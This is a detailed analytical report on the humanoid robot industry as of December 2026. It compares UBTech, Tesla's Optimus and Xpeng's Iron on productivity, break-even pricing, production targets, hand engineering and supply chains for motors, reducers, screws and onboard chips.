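Both research firms found that the use of humanoids is shifting away from shows and laboratories. But the 70% figure doesn't show that most humanoids work in industry, and Counterpoint's 18% for manufacturing and logistics is the better guide. The 18% figure also fits other reporting. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, for places such as power plants and data centres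 or for entertainment.

### Speed, success and supervision

The best-known figure for a humanoid's productivity comes from Tam, who told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. The interview appears in The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). Ngo (2026) had reported it by 26 January in *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*. A MERICS report, *Embodied AI*, mistakenly credits the remark to UBTech's founder and omits the lower end of the range.

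Tam is credible because he was speaking against his company's interest. But the article includes no timings or error rates, so "productive" could mean boxes per hour or something broader. Tam also said a person had to change the robot's hand when the robot switched tasks. UBTech hoped to reach 80% of human performance by 2027.

The only success rate in UBTech's August results is for loading and unloading, where a robot picks up a part, places it in a machine and takes it out again. UBTech's AI system succeeded 75% of the time in the laboratory. At that rate, a robot making sixty attempts an hour would fail fifteen times, and someone would have to fix each failure unless the robot could recover by itself. Factories are usually harder for robots than laboratories. The results don't include a success rate for stacking boxes, which is an easier job.

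Jiao Jichao, who heads UBTech's research on humanoids, was more optimistic about speed in the Yicai article. He predicted that a robot's total output over eight hours could gradually catch up with a worker's, because the robot doesn't tire. He also said that nobody had yet deployed fully autonomous, reliable, long-running robots on a large scale.

The newest model, the Walker S3, came out on 29 November. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) lists sorting, carrying, machine loading and inspection among the robot's tasks. 快科技's *优必选发布全新一代人形机器人Walker S3* (2026) reports many improvements, including 38% more efficient deployment, 76% less repair time and 46% better recognition accuracy. UBTech measured all of these against its own earlier robots, not against human workers.

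The 46% improvement in recognition accuracy is odd, because if accuracy means the share of objects the robot identifies correctly, the older model must have got fewer than 69% right. UBTech may mean something else, such as how precisely the cameras judge distance.

The most useful missing figure is the number of people who look after each robot. In a short video, a Walker that needs help every ten minutes could look as good as one that needs it twice a day.

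### Scripts, operators and autonomy

Humanoid robots in public usually work in one of three ways. In scripted motion, the robot repeats movements that engineers set in advance and corrects only its balance. UBTech's system for waltzing, boxing and gymnastics, in which the robot follows recorded human movements, is close to this. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely. UBTech also uses teleoperation to collect movement data, with motion-capture equipment, headsets and cameras. An autonomous robot chooses its movements based on camera images. UBTech uses a vision-language-action model for this, and says its robots can now handle a badly tilted container by themselves.

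Teleoperation is a normal stage in setting up a factory job at UBTech. The company first has a person steer the robot through the task to check that the robot is physically able to do it, then records data and trains a model. In the first half of 2026, it also tested controlling robots in other regions over wireless links. So people do sometimes control UBTech's full-size humanoids remotely, even though the company defines them as "non-remote-controlled".

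MERICS warns that robots in impressive demonstrations are rarely autonomous. The simplest check is to move the object the robot is about to pick up. A scripted robot will reach for the old position. Robots moving in perfect unison are also likely to be scripted.

Moving the object won't reveal whether a person is controlling the robot, because the operator can see that it has moved. A delay before each reaction can be a clue, but a slow AI model also causes delays. Cutting the wireless connection is a better test. A teleoperated robot will stop, while an autonomous one with enough computing power on board should carry on. Continuing to work therefore rules out teleoperation, but stopping doesn't prove it, because robots that run their AI on a distant server would stop too. The Walker S3 has a powerful onboard computer, so it should be able to pass.

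Viewers of a video can't run such tests, but they can look for a long, uncut shot at normal speed that includes some mistakes, and for a clear statement that nobody was controlling the robot. A company deserves much more trust if it also publishes how often people stepped in.

### The break-even price

According to a calculation by the Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities, cited by MERICS, a factory worker costs 80,000 yuan (about $12,000) a year, so a robot that replaces one worker can cost at most 160,000 yuan if the company wants its money back in two years. MERICS says humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average.

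This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. The break-even price is the annual wage multiplied by the payback period, the robot's relative productivity and the number of shifts it works. A robot that is half as productive as a person saves 40,000 yuan a year on one shift, so its break-even price is only 80,000 yuan. If it works two shifts, it does one person's work, and the break-even price is again 160,000 yuan.

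| Productivity compared with a worker | Break-even price, one shift (yuan) | Break-even price, two shifts (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| 80%, UBTech's goal for 2027 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
| 50%, the top of Tam's range | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| 30%, the bottom of Tam's range | 48,000 | 96,000 |

At half a worker's productivity, a robot costing 300,000 yuan would take 7.5 years to pay for itself on one shift and 3.75 years on two shifts. Even working around the clock, it would be worth only 240,000 yuan under the two-year rule. State subsidies can reduce what the buyer pays without making the robot more productive.

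The calculation also leaves out maintenance, electricity, installation and supervision, of which supervision matters most. If one attendant on the same wage looks after four half-speed robots, the attendant costs 20,000 yuan per robot on each shift. That is half of what the robot saves, so the break-even prices fall to 40,000 and 80,000 yuan. With one attendant for every two robots, the factory saves nothing, even if the robots are free.

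Some of the omitted factors favour the robot. Factories may pay people more for night work, and wages could rise. Kelvin Lau, an analyst at the investment bank Daiwa, argued that 80% of human efficiency might be enough because robots don't need breaks or holidays. But a slow robot on an assembly line can delay everyone after it, which is worse than losing half of one person's output. This is one reason to start with jobs such as stacking boxes, where a delay does less harm.

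### Training data and falling costs

The case for buying robots that don't yet pay for themselves is that using them helps to make better ones. Tam described a circle in which more robots working in the real world collect more data, which improve the next generation. Larger production runs should also lower the price. On this view, it would be a mistake to judge the Walker S2 as a finished product.

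The price argument has held up fairly well. In 2025 UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for 820 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is 760,000 yuan each, including services. The average fell 16% to about 640,000 yuan in the first half of 2026. 潮涌AI puts the gross margin on these robots at 66.8%, so each cost UBTech about 213,000 yuan to supply, which left plenty of room to cut prices.

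UBTech's Walker S3 may be much cheaper than the S2. 潮涌AI gave a starting price of 180,000 yuan (about $27,000) in September, before the launch. 中财网's *优必选Walker S3降价至18万 机器人量产拐点加速* (2026) repeats that figure and adds that it is about half the price of the S2, but this is a weak source, apparently a machine-made summary. The starting price may also buy only a basic version. However, Daiwa also reported a significant fall in the S3's cost after a call with management, according to 中金在线's *大行评级｜大和：优必选Walker S3实现显著成本下降，评级“买入”* (2026).

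At 180,000 yuan, a half-speed robot on two shifts would pay for itself in two years and three months, not counting the cost of supervision. At 80% of human productivity, it would take about seventeen months. So if the price is accurate and UBTech meets its 2027 goal, the Walker will make financial sense in factories that run two shifts and need few attendants. At MERICS's average prices, it would be much further from viable.

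The evidence for better performance is weaker. UBTech says it has collected about 11 million records from real robots, over 80% of them from industrial settings. Its AI also ranked first on Libero, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. But Jiao said that data were still expensive, partly because people have to operate the robots and label the recordings. Tam's circle works cheaply only when robots do most of a job on their own and the customer pays for their time. Until then, UBTech has to pay people to produce much of the data.

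UBTech has not reported a new productivity figure since Tam's 30% to 50%, although it has sold many more robots and launched a new model. Jiao said in August that discussing price and return on investment meant little at this stage. That is a reasonable view for a head of research, but factories have to discuss both before they buy in large numbers.

Daiwa expects explosive growth in demand for sorting robots in 2027, based on UBTech's trials and talks with customers. But Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, thinks conditions are not yet right for humanoids in factories. According to *优必选，追上了宇树？* (定焦One, 2026), he expects a breakthrough to take two or three years at best and five to ten at worst.

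## Tesla's Optimus and other humanoids made outside China

Tesla plans to sell Optimus first to companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock work, the kind of customer UBTech already has, but no company outside Tesla had received one by early December 2026. Tesla introduced the robot in 2022 and is now on its third version, which Musk says weighs about 70 kilograms. Like Tesla's driver-assistance system, Optimus uses an AI model that turns camera images directly into movements.

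### Optimus in December 2026

Reports disagree about whether Tesla's humanoid production line in Fremont, California, is running yet. *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a summary of Tesla's annual meeting by the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), says the factory has been making humanoids since October, and 刘 also describes the line as in production. But Phoenix's article on Musk's rivals says Tesla is still building the line, Modern Robotics & A.I. says Tesla is "bringing up" the line, and 克雷西 suggests that workers are still clearing the floor.

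Tesla is making some robots at Fremont on an unfinished line, which explains most of the disagreement. Its third-quarter results, published on 21 October, listed the line under "Early Ramp" and announced its first production-quality humanoids, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Musk said on the call that Tesla had installed most of the line, which should eventually make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. He said reaching that rate would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

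Tesla left the entry for Optimus's capacity blank in its October report, 易 points out, and gave no figures for output, orders or revenue. A million robots a year would be about half the number of cars Tesla delivers annually.

Tesla has also begun building a second humanoid factory in Austin, Texas. Developments Today's *Tesla shifts factory planning toward humanoid robots* gives its planned long-term capacity as 10 million robots a year. Musk called that number aspirational on the second-quarter results call, transcribed in Tesla (2026), and said the factory would make a later model, Optimus 4. If each robot needed as many harmonic reducers as 克雷西 reports for the current model, the factory at full capacity would use about sixty times the world's present output of these gears.

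Musk expects useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and deliveries to outside companies around the end of that year. He also told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. These statements are consistent if Tesla keeps most of the early robots. It wants 10,000 to 20,000 of them for its "Optimus Academy", where they will practise tasks and produce training data. But Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports Musk saying that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. Phoenix's summary places home deliveries after those to industrial customers, once output has grown, which seems more realistic.

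Tesla has not announced a price for Optimus. Musk has suggested $20,000 to $30,000, according to Ngo. Phoenix reports that the cost of making the robot is approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless two-seat taxi, which sells from $29,990. UBTech's Walker S3 reportedly starts at about $27,000, so Optimus may not be much cheaper than Chinese robots of its size.

Tesla's car business has to pay for all this in the meantime. In the third quarter of 2026, operating profit fell 56% to $718 million, while research and development spending rose 69% to $2.76 billion, some of it for self-driving cars and other AI projects. Tesla also cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from over $25 billion to about $20 billion. It did not say which projects would get less, so the effect on Optimus is unclear.

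### Production targets and what Tesla delivered

Tesla has fallen far short of its targets for the number of robots. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that in January 2025 Musk promised 10,000 that year. LongPort, an investment platform, gives lower targets of 5,000 for 2025 and 50,000 for 2026, and cites reports that Musk gave up on the 2025 target mainly because of the robot's hand. Tesla has kept to its start date for the production line, which techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, a repost of an article from The Verge, gives as before the end of 2026.

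| Date of target | Target | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 robots in 2025 | Almost 800 on the highest estimate |
| During 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Missed, reportedly because of the hand |
| During 2025 | 50,000 robots in 2026 | Production started in October; Tesla has published no count |
| January 2026 | First production line to start before the end of 2026 | Met in October |
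| October 2026 | First outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

The estimate of almost 800 is based on Counterpoint's count of installations. Omdia's count of shipments implies about 130, though Chan reports Omdia's count less precisely, as a few hundred or fewer each for Tesla and Figure, a Californian startup.

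Tesla had no outside customers, so neither estimate can be a count of sales. By a strict definition of shipments, Tesla shipped no robots in 2025, so Omdia probably counted some of the robots that Tesla kept for itself, and Counterpoint more of them. Even 800 robots would be only 8% of the January target and 16% of the lower one. According to Electrek, Musk admitted in January 2026 that none of Tesla's robots were doing useful work.

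Musk has since become more careful. Wayt's *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call* reports that when he was asked on an earnings call when production would start, he said he needed to "inject some reality into the situation". He refused to predict a production rate on what seems to have been the same call. His current dates for 2027 deserve somewhat more trust than his promises of early 2025, partly because he now explains what could delay them. Tesla still has to solve engineering problems to meet them.

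### Why production is harder than a prototype

Musk gave specific reasons for his statement that volume production is ten to a hundred times as hard as designing a prototype, though the figure isn't a measurement. On the second-quarter call, he said that the difficulty of increasing production is proportional to how many of the parts are new. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors, windscreens and body panels from existing suppliers. He said Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla had to make the parts itself or help other companies learn to make them.

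The production equipment is another problem. According to Phoenix's summary, Tesla makes nearly all of it in-house. Tesla therefore can't ask other users how to fix these machines, as it could with standard ones. It has to debug new machines that make new parts while the robot's design is still changing, and a change to the hand can require changes to the machines.

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, according to 易, and the scarcest one limits output. Having so many parts also makes quality harder to control. If each part had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, the chance that all 10,000 were good would be 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so nearly two-thirds of the robots would have at least one bad part. With a fault rate of one in a million, about 99% of the robots would have no faults. An engineer building a prototype can replace bad parts by hand, but that isn't practical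 in a factory making 20,000 robots a week.

Musk expects output to follow an S-curve, with a long, flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. The start is slow because manufacturers tend to discover bottlenecks one at a time. Electrek notes that the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, took over a year to go from first production to meaningful volume, even though Tesla already knew how to make cars. If Optimus took as long, it would reach meaningful volume in late 2027 at the earliest, which is about when Musk expects it.

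A prototype also only has to work for the length of a demonstration. Musk told investors that a robot that breaks down in the field weighs 70 kilograms and has no wheels, so someone has to carry it out "like a body". In October he was still talking about making sure Optimus would not wear out after a month of use.

Musk's estimate is more plausible for the robot he wants to build than for humanoids in general. AgiBot and Unitree already ship thousands of humanoids every quarter, which shows that a company can mass-produce some kinds without Tesla's resources. But most of their robots are smaller than Optimus or move on wheels, and many go to laboratories and shows, where a skilled, durable hand matters less than in a factory. UBTech is the better comparison, and it didn't ship full-size robots in the thousands until the second half of 2026, if it has done so at all.

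### How a robot hand works and why it wears out

In October 2025 Musk called the hand and forearm the biggest engineering challenge in Optimus, according to GMT8 Press. He pointed out that human fingers differ in strength and in the directions they can move. It makes sense to include the forearm because it holds most of the muscles that bend human fingers, which pull on the bones through tendons.

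Engineers can drive a robot's fingers in two main ways. They can put small motors and gears inside the hand, which keeps the mechanism short but leaves little room and makes the hand heavy and hot. Or they can put larger motors in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with tendon-like cables. This makes the hand slimmer and stronger, but the cables have to pass through the wrist and around several joints.

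The forces on a cable are surprisingly large. Suppose a fingertip presses on an object with a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram, at a distance of 8 centimetres from the joint at the base of the finger. If the cable passes 1 centimetre from the centre of that joint, it has to pull eight times as hard, with 80 newtons. The motor must pull harder still, because the cable rubs wherever it bends. For a cable sliding around a fixed guide, the required pull is:

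motor pull = pull at the finger × e^(friction coefficient × total angle of bend)

The angle is in radians. With a friction coefficient of 0.1 and bends that add up to half a turn, the motor has to pull with about 110 newtons. Friction takes up more than a quarter of that force, and it heats and wears the cable and the guides. Pulleys reduce the loss but take up space.

Over time the cables stretch or fray. The motor then turns by the right amount, but the finger stops in slightly the wrong place unless a sensor in the joint detects the error. Small gears also wear, because their tiny teeth carry heavy loads, especially when a finger hits something hard, and the joint then develops play. Lambert reports that one of Tesla's engineers said in October that custom gears in Optimus still raised reliability concerns.

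The surface of the hand also has to meet conflicting demands, because softer materials grip better but usually wear faster. Musk said the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and that a robot can't heal the way human skin does.

Factory work makes all of this worse because the movements repeat so often. A robot that grasps something every six seconds for two eight-hour shifts closes its hand 9,600 times a day, or about 3.5 million times a year. A hand that fails after a month has closed about 290,000 times, but it is still commercially useless. If a pair of hands cost $1,000, replacing them monthly would cost $12,000 a year, as much as the Chinese factory worker in Guotai's calculation earns.

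Other makers have had the same trouble. Figure said in November 2025 that the forearm had been the part most likely to fail in its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina.

### Tesla's claim to have the best hand and the best AI

On the January earnings call, Musk said he thought only Tesla had the hand, the AI and the production capability that a humanoid needs. By October he listed the AI, the hand and the robot's durability as unsolved, and expected full production to take at least another year. Tesla may still be ahead of its rivals, but by Musk's own later account it did not have everything he described in January.

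No independent evidence supports Musk's claim about the hand. Tesla has not given Optimus to outside customers, so nobody else has been able to measure how strong or precise its fingers are or how long they last in ordinary use. On the second-quarter call, Musk said Optimus would have human and then superhuman dexterity, but this is a design goal, and Tesla has not published test results for it.

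Chinese companies make similar claims with about as little proof. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai startup whose founder used to work for Tesla, sells a humanoid about 1.7 metres tall to customers that include hotels and coffee chains. The company says the robot's hands can make finely controlled movements. Chan reports that the robot costs about $99,000 and that the company had made only a few hundred by June.

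Lambert thinks Xpeng and Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker owned by the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, look at least as far along as Tesla. His view is a journalist's judgment, not a test result, but it helps balance Musk's because Lambert has no stake in the companies' marketing.

#### Real-world intelligence

The best argument for Tesla's AI comes from its cars. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice-president for AI, told investors that the team behind its driving software was using the same approach for Optimus. By Tesla's own count, its robotaxis have covered more than 10 million miles autonomously. This is evidence that Tesla can train an AI model to act on camera images in places it wasn't specifically programmed for.

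However, driving mostly involves avoiding contact, while a robot that packs boxes has to touch them with the right force, notice when one slips and adjust its grip. Tesla can't learn this from its cars, and it has no large fleet of working robots to collect data from. Elluswamy plans to train Optimus on observations of Tesla's factory workers, demonstrations by a special team and internet videos, and then let thousands of robots practise. Tesla therefore has to build the robots before it can make them good enough to sell. AgiBot had already built 20,000 humanoids by September, as many as Tesla wants for its academy, although most of them now belong to customers who may not share their data.

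Musk said on the second-quarter call that no existing humanoid could do general tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remotely controlled. His statement covers Optimus too, since he said only that it would be the first to succeed. In October he promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance would come within a month or two. Even a good video would not show how often the robot fails or how much help it needs.

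Another American company, Google, has had a stronger result. In November 2026 its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running the laboratory's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96%. UBTech reported a rate of 75% for loading and unloading machines. At sixty attempts an hour, a robot would fail two or three times with a 96% success rate and fifteen times with a 75% rate.

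The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, and packing parts may well be easier than placing them accurately in a machine. But Google's robot was on production lines, while UBTech's was only in a laboratory. Google has not shown that its robot can sustain this performance for months or match a worker's speed. The result still supports the view, which Chan reports, that by some measures the United States leads in AI for humanoids while China leads in mass production, hardware supplies and collecting training data.

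It also weakens Musk's claim for Tesla in particular. Google can compete with Tesla on intelligence without building a humanoid factory, because it can supply its models to companies that make the bodies. The United States may therefore lead in robot software even if Tesla doesn't.

#### Whether the human shape is worth the trouble

Some roboticists think Tesla and its Chinese rivals are competing to build the wrong kind of robot. CNN quotes RJ Scaringe, chief executive of the electric carmaker Rivian, who argues that the human body evolved for reasons that have nothing to do with factory work. Industry experts compare humanoids to a car shaped like a mechanical horse. Scaringe has an interest in the debate because he also chairs Mind Robotics, which he started in 2025 to make factory robots.

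Elluswamy answers that a human-shaped robot can learn from people. If its arms and hands move like a person's, a recording of a worker can serve almost directly as an example for the robot. This is a good reason for human-like hands and arms, but a weaker one for legs, which add weight and the risk of falling. UBTech's preference for wheels in its own Liuzhou factory also suggests that the case for legs is weaker. If the critics are right, a lead in humanoids will matter less to industry than Musk or the Chinese makers expect.

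### Manufacturing at scale outside China

In December, Musk said he had seen no company outside China that could compete with Tesla on manufacturing scale. Recent shipments are consistent with that remark. In the first half of 2026, all makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids according to Smart Analytics Global, or about 1,250 according to IDC.

Given those totals, no single non-Chinese company could have shipped many humanoids. The totals should cover Tesla, Figure, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Apptronik and 1X, which all make humanoids in the United States. Even if one of these companies had made every robot in IDC's estimate, it would have shipped a quarter as many as Unitree.

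Several of these companies plan to make many more robots. Figure said in March 2025 that its first production line could make up to 12,000 a year. In 2023, Agility announced an Oregon factory with capacity for more than 10,000 a year. Apptronik agreed in 2025 to have Jabil, a large contract manufacturer, build its Apollo robot. 1X, which started in Norway and makes a home robot called Neo, announced a deal in December 2025 to supply up to 10,000 robots by 2030 to companies owned by the Swedish investment firm EQT. These figures are capacities and options rather than deliveries. Figure's and Agility's factories alone could have made about 11,000 robots in six months, roughly nine times what IDC's figures allow for all makers outside China.

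Some of the robots have paying users. Agility's Digit has moved plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia since 2024 under a commercial contract with the logistics company GXO. Figure reported that its robots at BMW worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. These deployments are better evidence of useful work than most of China's shipments, but they involved only a few machines.

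These companies may have made few robots because demand was weak, not because they couldn't make more. Chan reports that humanoid startups in the United States and Japan are struggling to find buyers in industry. Chinese makers have state-owned customers and a rental market for shows, so they can produce in volume before their robots are good enough for most factories. Shipments are therefore better evidence of who is manufacturing at scale now than of who could do so if demand appeared.

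American executives have sometimes been too quick to dismiss what Chinese companies can make. When UBTech released a video in November 2025 of hundreds of Walker S2 robots marching into shipping containers, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, called it fake, according to Ngo. UBTech invited its critics to come and see. Its later deliveries show that it could build that many robots, though they don't prove that the video was genuine.

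A larger weakness in Musk's statement is that he uses Tesla as the standard. Tesla has not yet manufactured humanoids at scale either. He is relying on its record with cars and on a production line that is mostly installed but unproven. If experience with cars counts, Hyundai should count too, because it and its affiliate Kia sell about seven million cars a year, more than three times as many as Tesla. Lambert also thinks Boston Dynamics' robot is at least as good as Tesla's, which makes the omission harder to justify.

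In January 2026, Hyundai said it planned an American factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028. It also said Boston Dynamics had already committed all of its 2026 Atlas humanoids to Hyundai and Google DeepMind. If the factory opens on time and finds enough buyers, Musk's statement will no longer be true. But AgiBot was already shipping robots at a rate of about 18,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026.

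## Xpeng's Iron: how the electric car industry supplies robot makers

Several carmakers, including Hyundai, have moved into humanoid robots. Xpeng, which makes electric cars in Guangzhou, in southern China, is preparing to mass-produce a humanoid called Iron. CleanTechnica's *Is Musk Conceding Ground?* (2025) reports that Musk called Iron "not bad" in a direct message within days of its unveiling in November 2025, and added, "Other companies in the West are weak."

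Iron has not yet reached customers, so it does not contribute to China's lead in shipments. It matters to Musk's claim because Xpeng, like Tesla, is building its robot with the engineers, suppliers and software it already has for cars, and China has many more electric car companies than the United States.

### Iron in late 2026

Iron is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 62 kilograms, a little less than Optimus. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) lists 76 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, 42 of them in the two hands. The robot has soft skin and more than 1,500 touch-sensing points. Three of Xpeng's own Turing chips perform up to 2,250 trillion operations a second.

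The version Xpeng unveiled a year earlier was more ambitious. CGTN (2025) reported that it had 82 degrees of freedom and also used three chips, rated at a total of 3,000 trillion operations a second. Fewer joints make a robot cheaper and leave less to break, so Xpeng probably simplified the design for production. That doesn't explain why the chips' rated computing power fell by a quarter. Xpeng may be running them more slowly to save electricity, or rating them more strictly, but this is a guess.

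Iron walked so naturally at its unveiling that many viewers suspected there was a person inside. Tech Buzz China Insider reports that Xpeng responded with a single-take video and took the robot apart on site. The response was convincing, but a smooth walk is poor evidence that a robot can do a job.

Iron's software includes three AI models, which Xpeng calls VLM, VLT and VLA. They roughly cover understanding a scene, planning a task and moving. MERICS notes that Iron navigates using sensors with algorithms from Xpeng's self-driving work. He Xiaopeng, the company's chairman and chief executive, says Iron can map a new place after walking through it once. XPENG (2026) also claims the robot can carry out complex tasks without remote control, but its announcement gives no success rates.

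Xpeng opened its robot production line on 8 September. According to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026), the company has automated more than 80% of the line's core processes, and an Iron robot walked off the line by itself at the opening. By late November, the start of mass production had slipped to January 2027. Xpeng plans to try out the robots in its own showrooms in the first quarter and launch Iron commercially in the second.

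Electrek thought the September launch made Tesla look bad, because Tesla was still converting a car line, but pointed out that one robot walking off a line is not mass production. Tesla has since made its first production robots. In December 2026 the two companies were at about the same stage, each with a new line, a few robots and no outside customers. Xpeng aims to sell more than a million robots a year by 2030, according to Yicai Global's *Xpeng’s Third-Quarter Loss Shrinks 79%*. Tesla eventually wants to make as many at Fremont.

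Xpeng owns car factories, yet Iron will start as a receptionist and shop guide. On a results call covered by 孙 (2026) in *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*, He Xiaopeng explained that factory work demands skilled hands and a low cost, while safety and appearance matter more in shops and homes. He has also admitted that Iron's hands are still at an early stage and that the robot can't work in the rain. Twenty minutes of charging gives an hour and a half of work, so Iron can be on duty for just over 80% of the day.

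### What a carmaker brings to robots

Xpeng's biggest advantage over a robot startup is probably that it can borrow engineers from its car business. Nearly 10,000 people from that business are supporting the robot's development, according to Gasgoo, and spending on robot research this year is approaching 3 billion yuan (about $450 million). That comes to only about 300,000 yuan per person, and the money also has to cover prototypes and computing, so most of these people must be splitting their time between cars and robots.

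Xpeng also has an advantage with suppliers. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes a deadlock in which parts makers won't build dedicated production lines because too few people buy humanoids, and few people buy them because the parts are expensive. Xpeng has a better chance of breaking this deadlock because it orders parts for more than 118,000 cars a quarter, and a supplier may accept a small, uncertain robot order to keep its much larger and more secure car business. In September, Xpeng signed agreements with the suppliers it had chosen for Iron.

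Carmakers also know how to make thousands of identical machines that survive years of heat, dust and vibration. XPENG's *More than $900 million raised* (2026) presents this knowledge and the company's experience designing its own chips and control systems as among the main things it is transferring to robots. The driving software helps a robot avoid people and furniture, but it helps much less with picking things up, for the same reasons as at Tesla.

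Cheap batteries, the best-known strength of China's electric car industry, matter little for humanoid robots. Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the battery in the second version of Optimus holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and costs about $300, out of $55,000 for all parts. Free batteries would cut that total by about half a percent. A million such robots a year would need as much battery capacity as 23,000 Model S cars, a trivial amount for the industry.

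Battery quality may matter more than price. Xpeng plans to use solid-state batteries in Iron. These replace the usual liquid between the electrodes with a solid that is less likely to catch fire, which makes them safer for a robot that may fall over near customers.

Xpeng's car business also has to pay for its robots, and it is a weaker source of money than Tesla's. The company lost 870 million yuan (about $130 million) in the third quarter of 2026, and He Xiaopeng said he wanted the cars to become profitable partly to support the company's spending on AI. In August, investors including Tencent and Alibaba put more than $900 million into the robot division, enough to cover about two years of research at this year's rate.

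### Who makes the parts of a humanoid

MERICS reports that China is home to 63% of the key companies in the world's supply chain for humanoid robot parts, based on a list Morgan Stanley drew up in February 2025. The figure counts companies, not output or value, so a firm that makes ordinary brackets counts as much as one that makes a part nobody else can supply. China's share varies widely from part to part.

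#### Motors and magnets

A humanoid needs dozens of small electric motors. In each one, current flowing through copper coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets. The strongest magnets contain neodymium, and makers add dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when the motor gets hot. All three are rare earths, a group of 17 metals. A motor with weaker magnets would have to be larger to produce the same turning force, and an elbow has little room for a larger motor.

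China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chinese companies also make many of the motors. Analysts usually name two Chinese car parts makers, Sanhua and Tuopu, as the main suppliers of actuators for Optimus, though Tesla does not publish a list. The Swiss company Maxon and the German company Faulhaber have the strongest reputations for the tiniest motors, which go into fingers.

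#### Reducers

A reducer slows the fast, weak spin of a small motor and increases its force so that it can move a joint. In a harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup and presses the cup's teeth against those of a rigid ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by only two teeth, so the joint turns once for every 100 turns of the motor.

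Suppose the motor runs at 3,000 turns a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre, and the reducer wastes 20% of the power. The joint then turns 30 times a minute with a torque of 80 newton-metres, enough to hold about 13 kilograms at the end of a weightless 60-centimetre arm.

The cup bends twice with every turn of the motor, so it needs very good steel to avoid cracking. Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan built this business and still has the best reputation for durability. Its best-known Chinese rival is Leaderdrive, in Suzhou. Xpeng puts miniature harmonic joints inside Iron's hands to keep the hands human-sized.

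#### Screws

Some joints, especially in the legs and forearms of heavy robots, work more like a muscle, with a rod that pushes and pulls. A motor turns a screw, and a nut travels along it. The force is:

push = 2π × motor torque × efficiency ÷ distance the nut travels per turn

With a torque of 2 newton-metres, 80% efficiency and 5 millimetres of travel per turn, the rod pushes with about 2,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms. Steel balls or rollers between the screw and the nut carry that load. The parts have to be ground to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, or the joint will be loose in some positions and tight in others.

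China is weakest in the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. MERICS reports that Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan make 90% of them. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from an article by a Chinese investment fund, which may have wanted to stress how much of the market Chinese firms could still win. Small robots such as Unitree's need few or none of these screws because they mostly use rotating joints, while Optimus has used them throughout its arms and legs.

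#### Sensors and hands

The car industry has helped robot makers most with sensors. Chinese carmakers buy so many cameras and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) that robot makers can get them cheaply from Chinese companies such as Hesai and RoboSense. Cars don't need sensors that measure the force on a wrist or the pressure on a fingertip. He Xiaopeng has said that, besides images, robots need data on touch, pressure and temperature, which carmakers have never had to collect.

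A Chinese industry study cited by MERICS gives American companies an "A" for robot hands and computing modules, ahead of Chinese companies. For motors, reducers, screws and sensors, it gives Japan an "A", China and Europe a "B", and the United States a "C". These grades are opinions and don't single out Tesla, but they lend some outside support to Musk's view that hands are an American strength. They also suggest that the United States is good at designing hands but poor at making their components.

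#### Onboard computers

Most of the leading Chinese makers depend on the American chip company Nvidia. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer that runs AI models inside a robot. Unitree also uses Nvidia's simulation software to train its robots to perform complex movements, and Galbot used another Nvidia simulator to build its collection of practice grasps.

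This dependence is hard to end because a company that replaces a robot's computer must also adapt its AI models to the new chip and check that the robot still keeps its balance. American export controls have mostly not restricted these chips, because they have relatively slow memory and can't be linked together to train large models. MERICS thinks that could change as the chips become more powerful.

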